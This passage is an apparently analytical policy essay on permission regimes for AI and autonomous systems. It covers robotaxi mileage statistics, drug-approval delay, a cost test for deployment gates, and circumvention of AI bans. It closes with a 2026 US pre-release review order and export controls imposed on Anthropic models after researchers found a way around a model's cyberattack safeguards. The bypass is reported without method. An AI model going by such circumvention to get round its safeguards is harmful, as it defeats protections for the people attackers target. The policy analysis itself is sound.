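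Road miles are more useful as evidence of safety when there is already good reason to trust the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions, so the better question is how much the miles add to existing confidence in its safety.

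Suppose a car is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After studying the safety case, a reviewer estimates a 10% chance that it is bad. The car then drives 50 million miles without a death, which has a probability of about 90% for a good car and 8% for a bad one. That should lower the reviewer's estimate to 1%, after less than a fifth of the 275 million miles. A reviewer who started at 50% would still be at 8%. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, a limitation noted in the post, and a persuasive but mistaken safety case would make the reviewer overconfident.

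Waymo checks each software release against its safety case, yet its cars still drove into closed work zones in 2026. A safety case covers only the hazards the company thought of, and only to the extent that it tested them properly. California therefore has good reason to have outside experts read safety cases.

### When an update resets the count

Every formula above assumes that the system tested is the one people will use. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since an update can make a car more dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a bad update might have caused the problem. Waymo did not address her suggestion directly but said it tests every major update rigorously.

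Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, saying that dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics. But four weeks of driving is enough to show whether a new release has lost most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes. In that time the fleet drives about 16 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 11. For deaths, 16 million miles without one would rule out only a rate more than 17 times the human rate.

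Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be excessive, because some changes, such as a new map colour, do not affect how a car brakes. The more an update changes how the system makes decisions, the less the old evidence applies. Replacing that evidence is hardest for small companies. Waymo can replace its evidence on injuries in a month, but Doctronic completed fewer than 600 prescription renewals in nine months and would need a long time to reach even 250 again.

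### Two ways to be wrong

An authority can permit a system that turns out to be harmful, or withhold one that would have done good. Demanding more proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common. In an example from Kalra and Paddock, a car that would cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers has only an even chance of showing that it is safer, at the usual 95% confidence, after 5 billion miles. To raise that chance to 80%, it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles.

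Officials have reason to fear approving a harmful product more than delaying a good one. The family of someone killed by an approved product can name the product, and perhaps the official who signed the approval, but people who die because a better product came late rarely know that it would have saved them. Companies and patient groups press for faster approval, and which side wins probably depends on how recently something went wrong.

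### RAND's estimate of lives lost by waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, used a computer model to compare the lives saved by allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with the lives saved by waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Over the long term, early introduction saved more lives in every scenario.

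This result depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that they would get much better quickly without wide deployment. Waymo's record is evidence against that assumption. Over 271 million miles, less than one ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo drove more than half of those miles in California, which required a permit to drive without anyone at the wheel. Its experience supports letting small fleets start early and weakens the argument for selling cars to everyone as soon as they are 10% safer.

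The two RAND studies are also hard to combine. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of confirming that a car has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, so no authority could apply the 10% rule by counting deaths. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Zipper argues that comfortable robotaxis will lead people to travel more, so deaths could rise even if each mile is safer. The RAND model allowed for changes in how much people drive, but the objection is serious at a 10% threshold, where 11% more driving would cancel the gain. The objection is much weaker for cars as safe as Waymo's. Waymo says that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, which understates the growth required. If its cars replaced all human drivers and kept their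 82% reduction in injury crashes, driving would have to grow to more than five times its present level.

Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash caused by "even a relatively safe autonomous vehicle" could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, the delivery company that later received the first federal exemption for a driverless vehicle, and said he had no influence on the report.

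*Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) objects to how companies use such numbers. It quotes Tesla's claim that about 900,000 lives a year would be saved if all cars worldwide were as safe as Tesla's, and argues that debating only deaths crowds out other questions about how to use the technology. People who cite the RAND estimate against permits also tend to overlook that the harmful policy in its model is a twenty-year wait for near-perfection. California, by contrast, requires 100,000 test miles and a safety case, and Waymo was carrying paying passengers there within a few years.

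### Delay in drug approval

Economists have studied the losses from waiting for permission most thoroughly for drugs. Slow review had its best-known success with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and the drug did not go on sale in the United States at the time.

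In 1962, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the law had kept ineffective ones off the market. The law was probably not the only cause of the decline, because Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the productivity of drug research also fell, though by less, in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness.

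From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return, which made reviews faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years, less than half the low estimate of the benefit. They calculated the benefit by estimating how much money buyers and sellers had gained and converting that into years of life, rather than by counting patients who lived longer, so the result depends on how well drug prices reflect health.

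Rushing a difficult decision can still cause harm. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Nearly a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public alert from the agency. Such problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline and less common among those reviewed in under 200 days, probably because reviewers finish easy cases early and settle doubtful ones when time runs out. A deadline for AI permits would carry the same risk unless officials could grant a narrower permit when doubts remained.

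The evidence required should also depend on what happens to people who wait. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the percentage that would minimise total harm for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention. A patient who cannot use Doctronic can often get the same renewal from a clinic, which is a reason to require more evidence for Doctronic than for a tool that serves people with no other help.

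### A simple cost test

The same considerations fit into a rough test of whether a deployment gate is worth having. Let q be the chance that a new system is harmful, d the chance that review catches a harmful one, and H the harm it would do if released. Let B be the monthly benefit of a good system and D the number of months that review takes. The gate does more good than harm if

q × d × H > (1 − q) × B × D.

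The left side is the expected harm that review prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that people lose while they wait. H and B must be in the same units, such as the number of patients seriously harmed or helped.

With the invented values q = 0.1, d = 0.6, H = 500, B = 4 and D = 6, review prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 500 = 30 units of harm and loses 0.9 × 4 × 6 = 21.6 units of benefit, so the gate is worth having. If review takes nine months and nothing else changes, the lost benefit rises to 32.4 units and the gate does more harm than good. The break-even point is a little over eight months.

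The value of d depends on how much evidence officials collect. Suppose the harmful system has a fault that affects one patient in 2,000. A review of 250 cases has only about a 12% chance of including an affected patient. With d = 0.12, the gate prevents 6 units of harm and still causes 21.6. To reach d = 0.6, physicians would have to review about 1,800 cases, which would take longer and so raise D. A short review that cannot find the likely faults may be worse than none, because patients wait and get almost no protection.

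The test covers good systems that are delayed, but not those that are refused or those whose developers give up because review is too expensive. It also leaves out companies that fix a fault, or never apply, because they expect officials to find it. H is calculated as if nobody withdraws the harmful system early, so it should be smaller for a product that a regulator or developer can quickly switch off. The test also leaves out the possibility that people who are refused one system will turn to something worse.

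Nobody knows q, d or H accurately for a new AI system, and an advocate could choose values to support either side. The test is more useful for identifying which number a disagreement depends on. Doctronic's supporters stress B, the convenience of a $4 renewal, while Utah's medical board worries about H. Neither side can say much about d until the state publishes how often reviewers catch errors.

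### How stages change the balance

Staged permission lets some people use a system before review is complete, while officials collect evidence, which reduces the benefit lost to delay. In the example above, suppose a pilot provides a fifth of the full benefit during the six months. The lost benefit falls from 21.6 to about 17.3. Suppose also that a harmful system does 25 units of harm before officials stop it, so catching it prevents 475 units instead of 500. The expected harm prevented then falls from 30 to 28.5, and the net advantage of requiring a permit grows from 8.4 to 11.2.

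Real use can also raise d, because patients and road crews present problems that nobody included in a laboratory test. For this reason, Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with rules that officials revise at scheduled reviews as evidence arrives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, suggest considering how small short-term risks might lead to larger gains later.

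The advantage disappears if the first stage is large enough for one fault to hurt many people, or if officials cannot return the system to an earlier stage. California can send a robotaxi company back to an earlier stage, as it did when it returned Waymo's freeway driving to tests with a safety driver.

Later stages also have to produce enough evidence. If physicians check Doctronic's first 250 patients and the next 1,000 and find no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate falls from one in 84 to about one in 417, provided the software stays the same. After that, physicians review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic completed fewer than 70 renewals a month in its first nine months, so at that volume they would review no more than seven a month.

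## Where use goes when permission is refused

When an authority refuses or delays permission for a system, many people who would have used it will find something else, which may be safer or more dangerous. This is called displacement, and it can move use to another place, label, product or unsupervised channel. The cost test does not account for displacement because it counts people who cannot use the system as going without. If enough use moves to more dangerous alternatives, a permission requirement that passes the test can still do more harm than good.

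### Five kinds of displacement

A company refused permission can move to another jurisdiction, as Californian truck developers did when they tested in Texas. It can stay and sell the product under a different legal label, such as driver assistance, which needs no permit. Or it can put a human nominally in charge, such as a lawyer who signs drafts without reading them.

Some customers turn to a substitute that the rule does not cover, as when a passenger calls a human-driven taxi because Waymo's cars cannot use the freeway. Others turn to informal use, asking a general chatbot for the diagnosis or legal advice they would otherwise need from a professional.

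Authorities can detect some of these responses much more easily than others. A move to another state is visible because the trucks run on public roads under the company's name, but the state they left has no power over them. Relabelling is also easy to notice because sellers have to advertise, and the FDA based its complaint against WHOOP partly on the company's own wording. A nominal human decision-maker is harder to detect because the paperwork looks the same whether or not anyone read the draft. Sales figures can show a shift to a substitute product, but not why customers switched.

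Informal use leaves no record with the regulator. The company that runs a chatbot may keep the conversation, but if the user runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the only record may be on the user's computer. Most of what researchers know about informal use therefore comes from asking people.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health information. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had done so in the past year, based on a poll of 1,343 adults taken between 24 February and 2 March. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* puts the figure at 34%, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

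Much of this use is ordinary reading. Pew's headline figure of a third includes anyone who used a chatbot for at least one of eight purposes, such as learning more about a diagnosis a doctor had made. The purpose closest to a reserved act was "to figure out what's causing symptoms", which 25% of adults chose. That is a better estimate of informal medical use than the headline figure, though it still includes people who only wanted a list of possibilities to take to a doctor.

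In the KFF poll, 65% of people who had asked a chatbot about health said a major reason was to get quick information or support. Only 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford a health professional, and 18% that they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, those last two shares rose to 32% and 25%.

A larger survey by Gallup and the non-profit West Health, which asked about cost differently, covered more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay (2026). West Health reports that 27% of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% had been unable to. Still, 84% of these recent users saw a healthcare provider.

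KFF's figures are more consistent with chatbots replacing doctors. Of the users who asked about a physical problem, 42% did not follow up with a professional, compared with 58% of those who asked about mental health. Both surveys can be right, because a person may see a doctor about one complaint and deal with another alone. Not following up is often sensible, since many health worries need no appointment.

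None of these answers is about a regulator's refusal. In a later KFF poll, 17% of people who got health advice from social media said a major reason was that they had no regular provider, almost the same share as among chatbot users. That suggests people take quick, free advice from whatever source is available. Income data also support this. In Pew's survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so inability to pay can't be the main cause.

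The law may still have an indirect effect. Licensing limits who can treat patients, which raises the price of a visit and lengthens the wait. An authorised AI doctor could answer at midnight. A person who says they used AI because "it was quicker" may therefore be responding to legal restrictions without knowing it.

Comparing places with different rules would separate these causes better than asking people for their reasons. Illinois is a good candidate because its therapy law drove out at least one specialised app but left general chatbots available. But a national poll of KFF's size would include only about 50 people from Illinois, far too few to show whether more people there now use general chatbots for help with depression.

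### Legal help where no licence is needed

A British survey comes close to that comparison for legal advice. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people from December 2025 to January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of those 1,428, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it.

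Most Britons live in England and Wales, where anyone may give general legal advice, so a company could lawfully have offered them a purpose-built AI legal adviser. About one in six still consulted a general chatbot. Refusal of permission therefore cannot explain most of this use, and similar use in the United States would probably continue even if states relaxed their rules.

Chatbot users usually sought other help too. They drew on 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on a chatbot alone. Chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The gap in solicitor use could mean that chatbots replace some solicitors or that people who cannot get a solicitor try everything else, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

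Seventy-seven users shared their conversations. Some asked the chatbot to put a lawyer's email into plain language or to judge whether their solicitor had behaved reasonably. Graciela Dela Torre's dispute with Nippon began this way. Others wanted a draft complaint letter or reassurance. Users who volunteered may have had better experiences than those who did not, and the researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the answers.

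American evidence on motives is more limited. Rev, which sells transcription services to lawyers, found in its *Survey* that only 8% of users gave lower cost than a lawyer as their main reason for seeking legal help from AI. Speed and access were more common reasons. People may name speed because a lawyer was never a realistic option for them, so the figure does not show that lawyers are affordable.

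### Unapproved tools at work

An employer's chatbot ban restricts deployment much as a law would, on a smaller scale and without legal force, and employees often get around it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than 32,000 of them workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work. TechInformed reports that nearly half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools.

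Later estimates vary with the question:

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Use of AI without oversight by the IT department | Up to a third |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 employees in the UK and US | Use of tools the employer had not approved | 49% |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Use of tools the employee had found personally | 76% |

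The Lenovo figures come from HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, and BlackFog's come from IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Resume Now's highest figure is the weakest evidence of disobedience, because an employer may be happy for staff to bring their own tools. BlackFog sells software that stops data leaks, so it benefits when companies worry about the result.

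"Not approved" can mean that the employer said no, has not decided or never thought about it. The last two seem common, and even where a rule exists, workers cannot knowingly evade it if nobody has told them about it. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 41% of Resume Now's respondents had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer. According to Fortune (2026), 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for unsanctioned use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved.

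Delay may matter more than outright refusal. Thomson Reuters attributes unsanctioned use in government to slow procurement and approval, while free tools are available immediately. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of BlackFog's respondents considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option. This is a measure of opinion rather than behaviour, but it suggests that an employer could reduce unapproved use by providing a decent tool, and that a ban without one would probably be less effective.

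### Comma.ai gives its software away

In 2016 the programmer George Hotz and his company, Comma.ai, were preparing to sell the Comma One, a $999 kit that would add driver assistance to ordinary cars. Hotz considered it "about on par" with Tesla's Autopilot.

On 27 October NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, told Hotz in a letter that it was investigating whether the kit complied with federal rules. The agency demanded information and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the kit defective, Fortune (2016) reported. SlashGear's *Comma One Canceled After NHTSA Inquires About Safety* says that Hotz had 15 questions to answer. According to Electrek, he had until 10 November to respond before facing penalties of up to $21,000 a day.

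Hotz cancelled the product the next day. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016), he wrote that he would rather build "amazing tech" than answer officials and lawyers. A day later he told The Drive that his plan was "stealth mode". But at the end of November he released the driving software, Openpilot, free for anyone to copy, along with plans for a device that could run it in certain Honda and Acura cars.

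Fortune (2017) later described the letter as a threat to fine Comma.ai for putting untested technology on the road. According to Electrek, however, the threatened penalties were only for failing to answer it. NHTSA had not refused anything, and the company could have replied and kept its launch date. This was therefore displacement by the prospect of regulation, which never appears in a regulator's list of rejected applications.

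The release left NHTSA in a weaker position. The agency can question a company that sells one kit and order it to recall that kit. Once the software is public, each owner who installs it chooses which version to use, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. But building a device from plans takes more skill than buying one, so the free release may at first have reached fewer drivers than the kit would have.

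By February 2026, Comma.ai was operating openly, and on its page *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* it was inviting owners to install its own device, the comma four. NHTSA therefore again has a seller it can question. The history shows how quickly a developer can turn a regulated product into a public file, but it is not evidence that the public version was more dangerous. Establishing that would require comparing crash rates for Openpilot with those for whatever its users would otherwise have driven.

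### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data. Because the block was sudden and similar countries did not copy it, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere.

In the first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and it records the time of every public change. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Their output then recovered.

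The 50% fall was from a small base. Only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day, so the drop was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. They tested whether activity changed more in Italy than in the other countries between the four working days before the block and the four after it. The fall in releases, the earlier study's main finding, does not appear in this version. The block had no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or other tasks.

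Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days of the block. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the firmest result was that project owners accepted more of the code changes these programmers proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting novices or giving them code with faults they could not easily recognise. They have since superseded their 2023 result, so that paper no longer supports the claim that the block damaged productivity.

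The evidence on circumvention is the same in both versions. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. These points come from Google's index, which measures searches relative to a country's own peak, not the share of people searching. Use of one type of connection to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%, while use of standard connections barely changed.

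People who search for a tool may never use it, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on the use of private networks. They also could not tell whether the programmers in their sample were among those searching. The authority had not blocked close substitutes, including GitHub's own coding assistant, so a programmer could keep using AI without evading the block. The study shows that some people tried to get around the block, but not what share of ChatGPT use continued.

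The block was more effective at putting pressure on OpenAI than at stopping use, since many users could get around it. OpenAI had to deal with the authority if it wanted to keep doing business in Italy. The company responded to the authority's privacy concerns, and the authority restored access in late April.

### Countries where ChatGPT was never available

Four weeks is a short time to judge a restriction, but OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China has its own restrictions. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which researchers post before journal review. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its launch, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals.

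By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT's style in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Chinese chatbots are unlikely to explain the difference, because the first major one opened to the public only at the end of that month. Use was about the same with and without legal access in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rival, and the gap grew afterwards.

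Chinese scientists may have had more to gain from help with English, so their use might have been even higher without the restriction. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where the service was unavailable. This comparison helps, but it cannot remove every difference between, say, Chinese and South Korean scientists, such as how hard their universities push them to publish.

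Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. Their data show that scientists in China used ChatGPT despite it, but not how much use it prevented, since there is no record of Chinese preprints written with unrestricted access. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds, and they need only occasional access to polish an abstract, whereas a hospital that ran its wards on a prohibited service would need constant access.

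### Why some gates hold

Robotaxi companies have not responded to permit rules by running secret fleets. A fleet is hard to hide because it needs depots, staff and paying passengers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records more than nine million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, along with incidents in which a safety driver took control. Companies report this data themselves because they want to keep their permits.

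Prescription medicines are different, because pharmacists control access to them even when a patient's use of AI is private. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether they need a blood thinner, but a pharmacist will not hand over the tablets on the basis of its answer, since pharmacists who dispense without a valid prescription can lose their licences. Even with Utah's waivers, Doctronic has to put a licensed physician's name on every renewal. Some websites sell medicines without a prescription, so patients can get around this control too, but most still get a prescription.

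These cases suggest that a permission requirement can work when the operator is visible and has something to lose, because the authority knows whom to punish. If the operator is hidden, the requirement depends on a counterparty whose cooperation the operator needs and who refuses when permission is missing. The counterparty must then be able to check a credential that people without permission cannot easily forge or borrow.

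Advice meets none of these conditions. A user can get advice from a chatbot and act on it without anyone else's cooperation. Court filings come closer, since a clerk has to accept them, but courts let people represent themselves without a credential. Dela Torre could therefore file dozens of documents that Nippon attributes to ChatGPT, and the judge dealt with them only afterwards.

Developers, regulators and insurers can change which conditions apply. When Hotz published his software, he replaced one visible seller with many private users. A state that lets one physician approve thousands of renewals without reading them makes the credential less scarce, even though the pharmacist still checks it. By contrast, an insurer that refused to cover cars with unapproved driving software would become a counterparty where none existed.

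### Adding displacement to the cost test

A gate passes the earlier test if the harm that review is expected to prevent, q × d × H, exceeds the benefit people lose while they wait, (1 − q) × B × D.

Now let λ be the share of use that moves elsewhere because of the gate, and let r be how harmful that use is compared with the same use of the refused system. Refusing a harmful system still avoids its harm H, but the displaced use causes λ × r × H somewhere else, leaving a saving of H × (1 − λr). Displacement also reduces the cost of waiting, because people who find an alternative keep their benefit. Only the remaining share, 1 − λ, goes without. The test becomes

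q × d × H × (1 − λr) > (1 − q) × B × D × (1 − λ).

In the example with a six-month review, the original sides were 30 and 21.6. If half the use moves elsewhere (λ = 0.5) and is equally harmful there (r = 1), both sides halve, to 15 and 10.8. The gate still passes, but its net advantage falls from 8.4 to 4.2. If the displaced use is one and a half times as harmful (r = 1.5), the left side drops to 7.5 while the right stays at 10.8, and the gate fails. At r = 2 the gate prevents no net harm, and above that it increases total harm.

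For these values the gate passes as long as

r < 0.72 + 0.28/λ.

If a tenth of use moves to an alternative, the gate fails once the alternative is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as the use it replaces. That limit falls to 1.28 times if half moves and 1.03 times if nine tenths moves. A gate that lets use move elsewhere is therefore hard to justify unless that use is no more dangerous than the use it replaces.

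Displacement can also strengthen the case for a gate. If r is below 1, people who cannot use a harmful system move to something safer, such as a competent lawyer, or an ordinary taxi instead of a robotaxi that drives badly. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the left side is 22.5 and the right side is 10.8, so the net advantage is larger than in the original test.

The surveys do not measure λ. A third of Americans use chatbots for health, but λ should count only people who would have used the refused system and turned to something else because it was refused. The British figures suggest that many people would ask a chatbot anyway. Bao's results are compatible with a high λ for scientific writing, but the scientists apparently used the same product, so r may have been close to 1.

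The extended test still omits the harm to people who cannot wait and may use something worse while a good system is under review. It therefore understates the harm done by approval requirements when most of the systems submitted are good and the alternatives are poor.

An authority can lower the displaced share, λ, by giving people something lawful to use during the review. Suppose a supervised pilot cuts λ from a half to a quarter while r stays at 1.5. If we ignore the pilot's other effects, the two sides become 18.75 and 16.2, so the gate that had failed now passes.

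## Government control over the release of advanced AI models

The rules described so far apply to particular uses, such as carrying passengers or renewing prescriptions. A government can also control whether a developer may release a general-purpose model at all, which affects every use of the model. In June 2026 the US government invited developers to submit their most capable models for a voluntary review. Ten days later it used its older power over exports, and one of those models went offline worldwide.

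### A review nobody has to join

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump had planned to sign that draft on 21 May, but Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

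The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals mainly with cyberattacks. It directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can let the government examine it for up to 30 days.

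Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with its first outside partners, so the public may wait longer. The government and the developer choose those partners together. This early access is meant to give organisations such as power companies and banks time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to look for them.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise officials to require a licence or permit for releasing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so an official who wanted to require a licence could still look for authority in a different statute. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that completes the review gets no protection from later government action. A medical device maker with premarket approval, by contrast, gets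 some protection even from lawsuits.

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the White House asked companies to review it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The government has not published the finished framework, which reportedly excludes open models. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a developer has to submit or what happens if officials object to what they find.

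Leaving out open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can repair or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, even if a review finds a dangerous fault after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release matters more. A practical reason for the exclusion may be that Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models and have little reason to hand them to American security agencies first.

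### Eighteen days of export controls

The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released two new models on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

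On a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

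On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued the company's existing work. The promises were legally voluntary, but less so in practice, because Anthropic made them while its most advanced product was off the market.

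Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its newest model.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The letter cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around part of Fable's safeguards. In a later post on X, reported by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but he explained little about what they had feared.

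There is still a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic itself describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model underneath, so it relies on safeguards to keep that ability from the public. Three days after launch, officials learned that someone had bypassed one of those safeguards, and they may not have known how much further the method would go. Officials could later lift a pause on the service, but no one could make stolen hospital records private again.

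Anthropic mainly replied that the method gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product offered to hundreds of millions of people. It later tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. If so, taking Fable offline did not deprive attackers of any dangerous ability.

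The tests come from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The company adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. A published statement from CAISI would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

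Even if the danger was real, a ban based on nationality was poorly targeted. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a security engineer in Canada. It also took a defensive tool away from organisations that Anthropic had chosen because they protect important systems.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a rule that any weakness justifies a recall would stop every company from releasing new models. That follows only if officials treat every weakness alike. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale to rate the severity of weaknesses. Ratings would depend on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack become possible, how much skill the method takes and how easily others could find it. The June finding would score low on the first criterion.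 A shared scale would help officials decide when to act, but the companies writing it would prefer a high threshold for recalls.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted Congress to set up a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". California's order against Waymo shows what such a process can include. The Department of Motor Vehicles named the hazard, restricted only freeway driving and worked under rules that entitle a company to a prompt hearing. The letter to Anthropic named no specific hazard and covered every use of both models.

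### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

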